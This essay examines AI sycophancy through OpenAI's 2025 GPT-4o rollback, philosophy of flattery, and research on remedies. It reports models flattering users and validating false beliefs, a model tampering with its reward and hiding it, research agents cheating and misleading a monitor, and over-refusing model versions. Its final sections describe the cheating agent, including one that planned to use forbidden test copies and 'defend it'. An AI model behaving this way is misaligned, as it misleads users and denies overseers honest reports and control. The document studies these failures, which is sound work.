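Williams and colleagues had to train their chatbots on clicks from simulated users, but OpenAI could use real ones. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It withdrew the update within days because the new version was too flattering. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that week and a longer post on May 2.

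### Release and rollback

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. OpenAI says that for each update it tests many small training changes separately, combines them into a single model and then reviews the result. The April changes were meant in part to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It monitored users' reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Besides flattering users, the updated model had validated their doubts, fueled their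 anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the release, automated tests had generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of users who had the old one. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which was not an explicit part of their job, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company released the update based on the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

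Users' approval therefore affected the update twice. It shaped the model during training, and it helped decide whether the model would replace the old one, because the A/B test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, training on those clicks will make a model more flattering, and a test that counts clicks will record the change as an improvement.

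Yet feedback from users after the release helped convince OpenAI that the update was bad. The company first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may have liked the compliments at first and tired of them within days. Or perhaps many people disliked the flattery from the start, and the small test happened not to include them. OpenAI gave no figures that would show which explanation is right.

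### What OpenAI did not isolate

The rollback is good evidence that something in the update caused the flattery, because the earlier version gave more balanced answers to the same users. The rollback can't show which change was responsible. In an "early assessment" published a week after the release, OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually but that together they may have caused the flattery.

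OpenAI suggested that users' clicks sometimes favor agreeable answers, so that rewarding clicks rewards agreement. It also believed that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. These explanations are distinct, because a weaker main signal could make a model more sycophantic even if flattery had no effect on users' clicks.

The formula for constant rewards shows how this happens. Suppose a model initially agrees with a certain false claim 30 percent of the time, the main signal scores correction one point above agreement, and the pressure is β = 2. The developers then give a new signal 30 percent of the weight.

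| Signals used in training | Advantage of correction, in points | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 1.0 | 5% |
| 70% main signal, 30% a signal indifferent to agreement | 0.7 | 10% |
| 70% main signal, 30% a signal that favors agreement by one point | 0.4 | 16% |

The total reward is higher for correction in every row, but the model still becomes roughly two or three times as sycophantic when the new signal is added.

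After OpenAI gave users' approval more weight in training, the model flattered more, as the weak form of the dependence thesis predicts. But if users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not favor agreement, a new reward for tidy formatting might have increased flattery just as much, and the episode would not be evidence about users' taste for flattery. OpenAI could have tested this by retraining the model without the ratings and changing nothing else. It reported no such test in either post, nor did it publish the weight of the ratings or the rate of sycophancy before and after the update.

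Memory is another possible cause. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. This would fit the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues in which models corrected users less often after reading a profile of them.

It is also unclear how new the thumbs signal was. In its first post, OpenAI described learning from thumbs as part of how it normally shapes its models, but in its second it wrote that the update had "introduced" an additional reward based on them. Perhaps earlier versions had used the clicks in some other way. Germani and Spitale write that OpenAI's statement showed that human raters had rewarded cheerful, unconfrontational answers and that a reward model had learned to do the same. Sycophancy can plausibly arise that way, but OpenAI did not give this explanation in either post.

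### GPT-4o's return and retirement

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The ethicists Eisikovits and Turner recount in *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts* that many subscribers complained about losing GPT-4o's warm, enthusiastically agreeable tone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had to acknowledge that the company had botched the change. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

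These users missed a version that OpenAI considered more balanced, not the April update, which it had withdrawn months before. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had needed more time to move their work, such as brainstorming for creative projects, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It wrote that their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with more ways to adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded.

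OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day. That figure probably understates the model's appeal, because most users had no access to it. Even so, 0.1 percent of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 would be half a million. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported on people who tried to recreate it. OpenAI soon removed a warmer successor, GPT-5.1, as well, on March 11, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

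After the April rollback, OpenAI promised to test new models for sycophancy before release. Its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, now cover several related problems. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has sections on mental-health conversations with difficult simulated users, on cases that users had flagged, and on whether the model deceives people, for instance when its search tool is broken. Its chapters on health, hallucinations and alignment have no section named for sycophancy. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) also lists a test called MentalHealthBench, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) again has a section on deception.

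A test with simulated users in distress might catch a model that confirms their worst fears, as the April update did, but a model could pass that test and still call a clumsy poem brilliant. OpenAI may measure this kind of flattery too, either within one of these tests or without publishing the result, but readers can't track sycophancy from one model to the next using the section titles.

A single published score would not be enough either. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) lists agreeing with a false claim, praising users excessively and withholding corrective feedback among the behaviors called sycophancy, and a model could agree with false claims less often while giving excessive praise more often.

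### A company that needs its users

OpenAI responds to its users' approval. It released the April update because the people who tried it liked it, withdrew it when the reaction turned bad, and restored GPT-4o when subscribers protested. Its dependence on the public led it to release a more flattering model and then, the next week, to replace it with a less flattering one. Machiavelli's advisers would likewise have changed their manner if their prince had begun to reward the truth.

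Adam Smith's hatter could offend one customer in a hundred without losing much business, and OpenAI can do the same with almost any single user. But OpenAI serves all its users with a few models, which it trains on their combined clicks. If many users prefer agreement, that preference can therefore influence the answers everyone gets, including people who would rather hear the truth.

A company that charges a monthly subscription may still have a reason to flatter. It earns no more from a subscriber who chats all night than from one who asks a single question, but a subscriber who enjoys agreement may be more likely to renew, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for subscribers. Advertising gives a company another reason to keep people talking. ARY News' *OpenAI officially retires GPT-4o and legacy models* (2026) notes that ads were coming to ChatGPT's free and cheaper "Go" plans in the same week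 that OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

Eisikovits and Turner add that a likable chatbot may collect more personal data, if people confide more in a friendly machine. Germani and Spitale argue that when companies judge a product by engagement and retention, disagreement counts against it, so uncritical agreement may be an economically rational result of the design. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) says that some companies have reversed changes that made chatbots more agreeable, but that the commercial pressure to build engaging AI remains.

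These are good reasons to think a company can gain from flattery, but they are weaker evidence that OpenAI released the April update out of need. OpenAI would fail if all its users left, yet nothing in its account of the update suggests that many would have left if it had spent a few more weeks looking into its testers' doubts. The hope of a better-liked product is enough to explain the launch.

Germani and Spitale distinguish developers who deliberately use an agreeable model to keep people comfortable and engaged from well-meaning developers who accidentally produce one by training on short-term satisfaction. OpenAI, by its own account, belongs to the second group. The quick rollback supports this, but a company has an obvious interest in calling its own mistake an accident.

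### Users who missed the model

Flattery can also make the listener dependent. Katherine Atwell, who studies AI sycophancy at Northeastern University, told Scientific American that people may grow more dependent on validation from chatbots and turn to chatbots by default instead of to other people. Some users had become attached to GPT-4o, and ARY News described their grief on Reddit when the model was retired.

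It is less clear that they had become attached to flattery. Someone can miss a warm manner without missing false praise, and a novelist halfway through a book may not want to change assistants. Warmth and flattery are hard to separate in practice, though. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer, the models also became more likely to agree with false beliefs.

In August 2025 these users were in a position like the poor guest's. OpenAI could give or withhold something that some of them felt they needed and could not easily get elsewhere. They complained publicly and in large numbers instead of flattering OpenAI, and the first time they did, it worked. Complaining is riskier for a guest, who may lose his place at the table if he does it alone, than for subscribers, who can threaten to cancel together. The strong form of the dependence thesis allows for candid dependents, but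 this case shows how much a dependent person's behavior varies with what he can do besides please.

The philosophers Eylon and Heyd (2008) argue in *Flattery* that the people who receive flattery are often needy themselves. Even an absolute dictator wants some warmth and personal attention, they argue, so nobody can be completely safe from flatterers. King Lear's elder daughters could manipulate him only because he longed to hear that they loved him. His need explains why their flattery was so well rewarded, though not why they flattered him.

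Eylon and Heyd also mention that a listener can take pleasure in a compliment even when he sees through it. They quote George Bernard Shaw: "What really flatters a man is that you think him worth flattering." A patron can enjoy the thought that his guests go to such trouble for him. A chatbot that compliments millions of people a day has not singled anyone out, so a user who remembers this loses that pleasure, though he may still enjoy the words.

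### A speaker with no interests

Germani and Spitale object to calling a model sycophantic because a sycophant seeks some advantage and a model has no interests. They base this partly on the history of the word, which they argue has always named someone who acts for a purpose, whether an Athenian accuser or a modern flatterer. Batzner and colleagues likewise observe that the traditional idea of calculated insincerity for personal gain assumes a human agent with motives. Du and colleagues add that AI systems have no social position. This distinguishes a model from the guest, who flatters a man above him.

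The history of the word "sycophant" is a weak argument by itself, since a word that once meant an accuser and now means a flatterer can change again. Germani and Spitale also worry that people who think of the model as a sycophant may blame it and try to teach it better manners instead of examining the rewards that made flattery common. This concern is reasonable, but the April episode suggests that the word need not mislead people in this way. OpenAI called the model's behavior sycophantic and looked first to its own reward signals and release decisions to explain it.

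The objection does succeed against a literal version of the dependence thesis, because nobody has shown that GPT-4o needed anything from its users.

But selection can produce flattering speech even when the speaker has no motive to flatter, just as it can color a flower that has no plan to attract bees. Williams and colleagues describe training on human feedback as giving models an incentive to manipulate vulnerable users. "Incentive" is convenient shorthand, but their results would be the same if the model had no goals.

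Eylon and Heyd define flattery by its purpose, which is to make the listener think well of the flatterer. Even a true compliment is flattery if a person gives it for that reason. This definition seems to support the objectors, but Eylon and Heyd think such a compliment is wrong because the flatterer would just as readily have said something false if that had been more useful. His words therefore give the listener no knowledge, even when they happen to be accurate. Eylon and Heyd add in a note that a flatterer who doesn't know his own reasons is unreliable in a similar way.

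A model can be unreliable in this way too. Suppose half of all business plans are sound, and a chatbot praises 95 percent of the sound ones and 90 percent of the unsound ones. Praise then justifies raising a user's estimate that his plan is sound from 50 percent to only 51 percent. If the chatbot praised only 10 percent of the unsound plans, its praise would justify raising the estimate to 90 percent. The user can work this out without knowing anything about the chatbot's motives.

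A chatbot's praise is flattery, in the causal sense, only if it is common because it pleased people. Unreliability alone is not enough, just as a broken thermometer that always reads 20 degrees does not flatter anyone. This is another reason to regret that OpenAI published no test of the thumbs signal. If users' clicks favored praise, the flattery in the April update came at least partly from their approval, but if the new signals merely diluted the main one, the extra praise was more like a malfunction.

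Ibrahim and colleagues avoid the question of motive by defining a model's sycophancy only by its output, as affirming what users believe whether or not it is correct. This definition is easy to test, but *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public writing, points out that calling a model sycophantic still accuses it of insincerity, even though the usual measurements only compare agreement with correction.

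The fault may lie in how developers combine people's preferences, rather than in a motive or a single answer. Humphreys (2025), in *Human-in-the-feedback-loop*, asks, without treating the model as an agent, whether this process can produce a collective epistemic vice, a harmful habit in dealing with knowledge. In April 2025 each click may have been a harmless response to a kind answer, and the harm would come from training one model on the total of a great many clicks.

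### Flatterer or obsequious person

Eisikovits and Turner agree that chatbots are not aware of anything, and say that calling them sycophantic describes patterns of behavior, not character. In an academic paper, they still apply Aristotle's scheme to chatbots. According to a summary, *Philosophical analysis of sycophancy as artificial vice rooted in RLHF* (2026), they compare AI to the obsequious person, who isn't seeking gain, and the companies that profit from AI to the flatterer.

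One way to test the comparison is to remove the profit, which matters only to the flatterer. Developers normally leave a released version's parameters fixed, so that version gets no further reward for pleasing anyone. It still praises people, including those who never click on anything, so by this test it is obsequious rather than a flatterer.

The result changes if the test covers a series of versions. When developers stop rewarding agreement and start rewarding correction, the next version will probably flatter less, just as a flatterer starts to criticize when his host pays for criticism. The series is therefore more like the flatterer, whose behavior depends on what he gains, although any single version is like the obsequious man.

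The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained encouraged the 2 percent of users who rewarded encouragement and gave sound advice to the rest, who preferred it. Both a calculating flatterer and someone who only wanted to please would do this, so asking whether a model flatters everyone is less useful for telling them apart.

The comparison fits badly if the obsequious man is as Eylon and Heyd describe him, because nobody has found anything like his loneliness in a chatbot. He hopes that praise will turn a distant superior into a friend. He is partly sincere, doesn't fully understand his own motives and depends too heavily on other people's regard. Aristotle wrote that such a person has no end in view, but Eylon and Heyd attribute a psychological need to him.

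Eylon and Heyd go further and say that all flattery comes from inferiority or need, material or psychological. That would make the strong form of the dependence thesis true almost by definition, but it would also rule out cases that others have taken seriously. They conclude, for instance, that rulers can't normally flatter their subjects, although Plato thought that a tyrant had to. They also discuss the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who allowed for more causes and thought a person might flatter out of a mere craving to please, to avoid some evil, or to get something he needed. A model at most resembles the person who craves to please, and only in what it says.

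A model would come closer to the flatterer if it pursued reward for its own sake. *Governing AI through character* describes research in which Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, beginning with political sycophancy and becoming more serious. The model later tampered with its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it tried to hide what it had done. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never tried to do so in 100,000 trials. A speaker that wanted the score would be expected to tamper with it, but the tampering was rare, and the model may only have been extending a habit of exploiting flaws in its tasks.

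The companies aren't perfect examples of the flatterer either. OpenAI stood to gain from a model that people liked, but it says it did not intend the resulting behavior. No employee chose the compliments, and the model that produced them had no profit motive.

In a hat shop, too, one person could do the flattering while another depends on the customers' favor. Suppose the owner tries out several salesmen and keeps the one whose customers leave happiest. This salesman has a private income and wouldn't mind losing the job, but he can't bear to disappoint anyone, so he tells all the customers that their hats suit them. The owner never asked for flattery and may not have noticed it, but he needs customers, which is why he kept this salesman instead of the blunt ones. The strong form of the dependence thesis is false of the salesman, because he needs nothing from the people he praises. But the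 owner's dependence on their favor still explains why they hear so much praise.

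## Remedies and what happened when they were tried

The owner of the hat shop could make his salesmen more candid without changing what any of them needs. He could ask another hatter to judge their advice, wait a month before asking customers about it, dock a salesman's pay for each undeserved compliment, or just tell the staff to be honest. Developers and researchers have tried or proposed a counterpart of each for AI models. If flattery falls when only the reward changes, that supports the view that gain causes it. These remedies are a poor test of whether need causes it, because Diogenes' cure was to need less, and a model has no need for food that it could reduce.

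### Judges who are not the listener

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that independent raters, who have no stake in a stranger's business plan, would make models less sycophantic, but they report no measurement. The reform of pollution audits in Gujarat is an encouraging precedent, though it changed more than who chose the auditors.

Having someone other than the user judge an answer protects against vanity better than against ignorance. In Sharma and colleagues' study, some crowdworkers chose persuasive falsehoods even though they were strangers to the user. Internet access might have helped them more than further distance from the user.

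Developers can also replace the rater with a language model that compares answers according to written principles. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) offer a hint about the effect in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They tested two public reward models, Starling-RM, which was trained only on a language model's preferences, and UltraRM, which was trained on a mixture of human and machine preferences. They had an assistant comment on poems that the user said he liked or disliked, and let each reward model pick the best of up to 32 comments. As the number of comments grew, Starling-RM's picks depended less on the user's opinion of the poem, while UltraRM's depended on it more.

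This is weak evidence in favor of AI judges, because the two reward models also differed in size and in the rest of their data. The language model that supplied the preferences for training Starling-RM had shown sycophancy in other tests. When developers used Starling-RM's scores to train an assistant by reinforcement learning, the assistant became slightly more sycophantic.

Replacing people with an AI judge removes the listener's pleasure from the process, but the developer still has to choose the judge's standards. The rubric experiment showed that even standards that sound harmless can reward flattery.

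Rewards based on checkable answers depend less on raters' taste. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a test of a computer program gave points for agreeing with a user's wrong answer, the test would contain an error that the developer could fix. A reward model that favors agreement may contain no error, because it may accurately record what raters preferred. Shapira and colleagues report no experiment on this remedy either. It also applies only to questions with checkable answers, so a test can catch a wrong Fibonacci number but not false praise of a poem. Checkable rewards for arithmetic might do as little for marriage advice as the added safety data did in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

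### Ratings after the consequences

Developers usually ask for a rating at the end of the conversation, when the user can only guess how the chatbot's advice will turn out. The chatbot's own words have shaped that guess, so it can earn a good rating by making the user too hopeful. By contrast, a shopper who buys a television because the salesman praised it will soon find out whether it does what he needs.

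*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the rating. The rater judges the conversation only after a language model has simulated the user acting on the advice and what happens next. Simulation avoids the delay and harm of letting real people act on bad advice.

In the main experiment, a large Llama model played the customers and supplied the outcomes, while smaller Llama models learned to be shop assistants. The assistant could see a table of three products, and the customer could not. Liang and colleagues scored how well the customer really did:

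- Buying nothing scored 0.
- Buying a product without the required feature scored −1.
- Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a $400 model would have done scored 0.8.

When the assistants learned from immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose during training, but the true score fell below zero. One assistant told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two of the televisions had it, although none did. Satisfaction and the true score rose together when the assistants learned from ratings given after the outcome.

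Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with help from one of two trained assistants. The participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Result | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
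| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

On average, the people with the first assistant did worse than if they had bought nothing, but before they knew the outcome, they were as satisfied as the others. A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant or to fear that honesty would drive customers away.

Both assistants learned from a customer with the same power to reward them, so the experiment comes close to isolating the effect of what he knew when he used that power. The assistant's honesty improved even though it still depended on approval just as much, which is much as Machiavelli hoped would happen to advisers whose prince rewarded frankness.

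The simulated outcomes don't have to be accurate for this to work. The assistant's sales talk isn't an input to the simulator, so the assistant can't make the simulated television any better by praising it. An inaccurate simulator may still reward bad advice, but it gives the assistant no reason to mislead anyone.

Delayed ratings help less where no consequence ever exposes the flattery. A host who hears that his poems are brilliant may enjoy the compliment just as much a year later, unless a publisher has rejected them. Liang and colleagues also tested their models on a general measure of sycophancy, on which lower scores are better. The original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the one trained on delayed ratings 0.667. These differences are small, though the training covered only shopping.

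### A price on agreement

A developer can also leave the ratings as they are and charge the model for agreeing with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest charge that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. On a prompt where the user believes something false, they replace the reward model's score r with

corrected score = r − λA

where A is again 1 for agreement and 0 for correction, and λ is the size of the penalty.

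Training under pressure β now multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β(r − λA)), apart from the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let M₁ be the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing answers that the starting model would give, and M₀ the same average over its corrections. Then

odds of agreement after training = odds before training × (M₁ / M₀) × e^(−βλ)

The odds stay where they were if the last two factors cancel, which happens when

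λ = (1/β) × log(M₁ / M₀)

If M₁ is no larger than M₀, training would not have increased agreement anyway, and the right penalty is zero.

When all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections get another, this λ equals the reward gap. In the earlier example, a gap of +0.5 and a pressure of 2 raised agreement from 30 to 54 percent. A penalty of 0.5 would keep it at 30 percent, and a penalty of 1 would lower it to 14 percent.

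When scores vary, the right penalty depends on the pressure. In the earlier case with a few excellent corrections, the formula gives a penalty of about 0.4 at a pressure of 0.5. At a pressure of 2 it gives none, because the excellent corrections win without a penalty.

The penalty lowers the reward for every agreeing answer by the same amount, so training still favors clear answers over muddled ones, both among answers that agree and among those that don't. Shapira and colleagues prove that no other way of preventing an increase in sycophancy stays closer to the result of ordinary training, as measured by KL divergence. But the minimum penalty only prevents an increase, so a model that agreed with a false claim 30 percent of the time before training will still do so afterward unless the developer sets a larger penalty.

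Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average. It will be too low for some prompts and too high for others. For example, if half the prompts have a gap of 1 and half have no gap, a penalty of 0.5 lets agreement grow on the first half and discourages it more than necessary on the second.

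### Why the penalty needs a good detector

To apply the penalty, the developer has to know that the user is wrong and that the answer agrees with him. Neither is easy to detect automatically. Shapira and colleagues note that users often only imply what they believe, and that a model can endorse a belief by mentioning some things and not others, which is hard to distinguish from neutrality. Training will also teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes.

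Suppose a model agrees openly with a false claim in 25 percent of its answers and subtly in another 5 percent. The detector misses the subtle agreement, as it would miss Plutarch's flatterer with his harmless criticisms. The reward gap is 0.5, the pressure is 2, and the developer sets a penalty of 1.5. After training, open agreement falls to about 4 percent, so the detector shows a large improvement. But subtle agreement has tripled to about 16 percent, and the model still agrees with the false claim in about a fifth of its answers.

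Papadatos and Freedman tested a penalty of this kind before Shapira and colleagues derived it. Their detector was a probe, a small classifier that reads a reward model's internal numbers while the model scores an answer. They trained it on about 400 labeled examples, and it classified 94 percent of the test examples correctly.

When trained on examples in which users gave opinions, the probe learned to treat any agreement as sycophantic, so it would have penalized a model for agreeing that the earth is round. Papadatos and Freedman therefore added examples in which users made factual claims, and labeled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong.

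The researchers measured how far the user's opinion swayed an assistant's comments on a poem. Starling-LM, for example, was warmer than usual 70 percent of the time when the user said he really liked the poem and only 7 percent of the time when he said he really disliked it, a difference of 63 points. When the researchers used UltraRM to pick the best of up to 32 comments, this difference grew with the number of comments. When they subtracted the probe's score from UltraRM's, the difference shrank instead. Picking with Starling-RM had already reduced the difference, and subtracting the probe's score reduced it further.

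The test supports the idea that the criterion for a reward controls how much flattery it selects, since the comments all came from the same assistant. However, it only selected among existing comments, so no model could learn to get around the probe. The test also resembled the probe's training data, which included comments on other poems. In those examples, the comment labeled as not sycophantic was merely more neutral, so the probe may have scored bland comments above honest criticism.

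### Repairs that nobody rated

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for remedies. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models. They worked on ten kinds of failure, one at a time. For sycophancy, they trained Qwen3.5-2B, with about half an hour on one processor for each attempt.

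The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one a method closed. It combined several tests so that a method had to improve on all of them. The best method for sycophancy closed 26.4 percent of the gap. According to Anthropic, the figures for the ten failures ranged from 26 to 96 percent, which puts sycophancy at the bottom.

The best method's results varied widely across the three tests in the combined score. It closed about 68 percent of the gap on feedback about users' work, such as poems and business plans, and 33 percent on judgments of personal conflicts. The overall figure implies that it closed only about 8 percent on the third test, in which users suggest wrong answers to factual questions. Evidently, a method that reduces excessive praise doesn't always work as well on excessive agreement.

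The winning method pushed the model's internal numbers away from a direction associated with sycophancy, which produced a more candid version, and then trained the original model to answer as that version did. It used no ratings. The best result was 6 percent when Chen and colleagues allowed only imitation of example answers, and 18.7 percent when they also allowed the model to learn from a frozen copy of itself.

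This result fits the earlier finding that models can become sycophantic without approval training, because it shows that they can also become less sycophantic without being rewarded for candor. But Chen and colleagues repaired a finished model and did not test whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning, including more training on users' approval.

For every failure, including sycophancy, the top method also did better than the original model on a test the agents had never seen. But success on the tests didn't guarantee good behavior in open conversation. In a separate run, agents limited to unusual ideas beat the original run's score on sycophancy, yet in long conversations with an AI auditor, the resulting model was only slightly less sycophantic than the untrained one. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier system that also reduced sycophancy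 with little human involvement.

### Telling the model to be candid

A developer can write down how the model should behave instead of changing the reward. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for this. The February 2025 version, as quoted in *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), says the assistant shouldn't "just say 'yes' to everything (like a sycophant)" and may push back politely when a request conflicts with established principles or the user's own interests.

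Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says more about character. It calls for helpfulness that doesn't come from servility, and for a sense of security that doesn't depend on other people's approval. The Model Spec sets out when a model may contradict a user, while the constitution describes a model that could bear to lose the user's favor. That character is closer to Diogenes, and the constitution is the only one of these remedies aimed at anything like need. But describing a model as secure doesn't make it secure, and a text of this kind can affect a model only if training or instructions use it.

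The April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that a written rule is not enough to prevent sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledged that its Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the company released the update. OpenAI had earlier reported early results on how well its models followed the Model Spec in a broad range of situations, which showed progress over time and room for improvement.

The evidence is better for instructions that a model reads at the start of each conversation. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in 500 conversations with a simulated user who kept pressing for the answer he wanted. In one example, a team lead is frustrated with a colleague who missed a deadline and wants the model to agree that the delay was deliberate. Agreeing without evidence counts as sycophancy. Ignoring his frustration, exaggerating what he feels or overriding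 his choices is scored separately, as a failure of validation.

With an ordinary system prompt, the eight models were sycophantic in 26 to 64 percent of the conversations meant to test for it. A prompt with instructions to put accuracy first sharply reduced the rate in all eight. Four of the models also received a balanced prompt, with instructions to hold their position under pressure but recognize what users had said about themselves. The table gives the failure rates for two of these four.

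| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash: validation | GPT-6 Astra: sycophancy | GPT-6 Astra: validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |

The prompts changed neither the models' training nor what the simulated user wanted, so a model can flatter much less even when everything that might count as its dependence stays the same. One explanation is that developers train models to follow the system prompt, so an instruction to be accurate works like permission from someone who outranks the user. The advisers Machiavelli described had similar permission to speak freely.

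This permission applies only while the prompt is in use. The experiment also can't show whether training on a constitution would have the same effect. To find out, researchers could train copies of one model on a constitution with and without the passages on servility and approval, then test them all in similar conversations without any special prompt.

### Coldness and needless refusal

The most common worry about these remedies is that they will replace flatterers with the cross and contentious people whom Aristotle thought just as bad. In the experiment by Pulipaka and colleagues, the models became colder under the accuracy prompt but did not become stubborn. The judge found no case in the 16 main test runs of a model refusing to change its mind when the user had supplied good evidence. The models did, however, more often ignore or misrepresent what the user had said about his feelings.

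About half of those failures were serious, changing the substance of the reply or persisting across several replies, while nearly all the remaining sycophancy was mild. In a smaller test, a shorter, three-sentence accuracy prompt also increased validation failures in three of four models, and a version that explicitly allowed warmth still did so in two.

The balanced prompt avoided this drawback but left more sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote it with their own scoring rules in mind, so it shows what is possible on their test and may work less well elsewhere. Even so, it is good evidence that one can be candid without being cold, like the friend in Plutarch's essay.

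Training can overcorrect by making a model refuse too much. Chen and colleagues had twelve agents spend a week trying to reduce ten failures at once in a larger model, GLM-4-32B. The best version that passed every check closed 16.7 percent of the gap on sycophancy and delusion. Another version closed 64.5 percent, but the researchers rejected it because it turned down too many harmless requests. Of the 73 versions they rejected, 69 had this fault.

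A model that won't discuss a business plan can't flatter the person who wrote it, so it will get a perfect score on a test that counts only flattery. The smaller figure of 16.7 percent is therefore a better estimate of what the agents achieved. A longer search or a different method might have improved on that figure by producing a version that was both candid and willing to help.

### Checks before release

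Developers choose which version of a model to release, and this choice can favor flattery even if training doesn't. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised other changes besides tests for sycophancy:

- It would treat problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and users in an A/B test liked the new version.
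- It would sometimes let volunteers try a version early and comment on it.
- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

OpenAI's promise to let testers' doubts outweigh users' approval is the most relevant to the dependence thesis. If OpenAI keeps it, a version can no longer be released just because it pleases the people who try it. Letting volunteers try a version early is a weaker safeguard, because volunteers are still users and may enjoy compliments as much as anyone.

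OpenAI's post describes plans but reports no measurements of their effect. A fair test would be to use the old and new rules to choose from the same candidate versions, then compare how flattering the chosen versions are.

In the conversations that Pulipaka and colleagues studied, 94 percent of the sycophantic failures came after the model's first reply, so a release test with one question and one graded answer would miss most of them. The most common failure the judge found under the ordinary prompt was giving up a sound position because the user insisted.

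### Users who want flattery, and judges who replace them

Some users will still prefer flattery, however the developer changes the training reward. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study were about equally satisfied with the honest assistant, but they wanted a suitable television, so a false answer was no use to them. A man who shows a chatbot his poems may want the compliment itself. A company that penalizes agreement may lose him to a competitor that offers it, so even with this remedy, the company still depends on its users.

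A developer who stops relying on users' approval needs another judge, and the model can learn to produce whatever that judge rewards, just as it did with users. Pulipaka and colleagues released their test to measure models and warn against training on its scores. Their judge applies ten rules, and a model trained against it would learn to give answers the judge accepts, which would gradually diverge from honest and tactful ones.

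Chen and colleagues saw something similar when they gave a team of agents only one test to improve on. The test was for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. The team's best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that test. On two related tests the team hadn't worked on, it closed 2 percent of one gap and widened the other by 12 percent. It is harder to improve on several tests at once by accident, especially if the scoring rule gives no credit unless all of them improve. That rule is stricter than the market Adam Smith's hatter faced, since he could lose one customer in a hundred without much harm.

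A monitor also read each of the agents' proposals and rejected any that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and eight of those involved trying to mislead the monitor. One agent working on a way to reduce sycophancy planned to train a model on prompts that copied a sycophancy test, which the rules forbade. It intended to vary the wording and wrote in its reasoning, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern."
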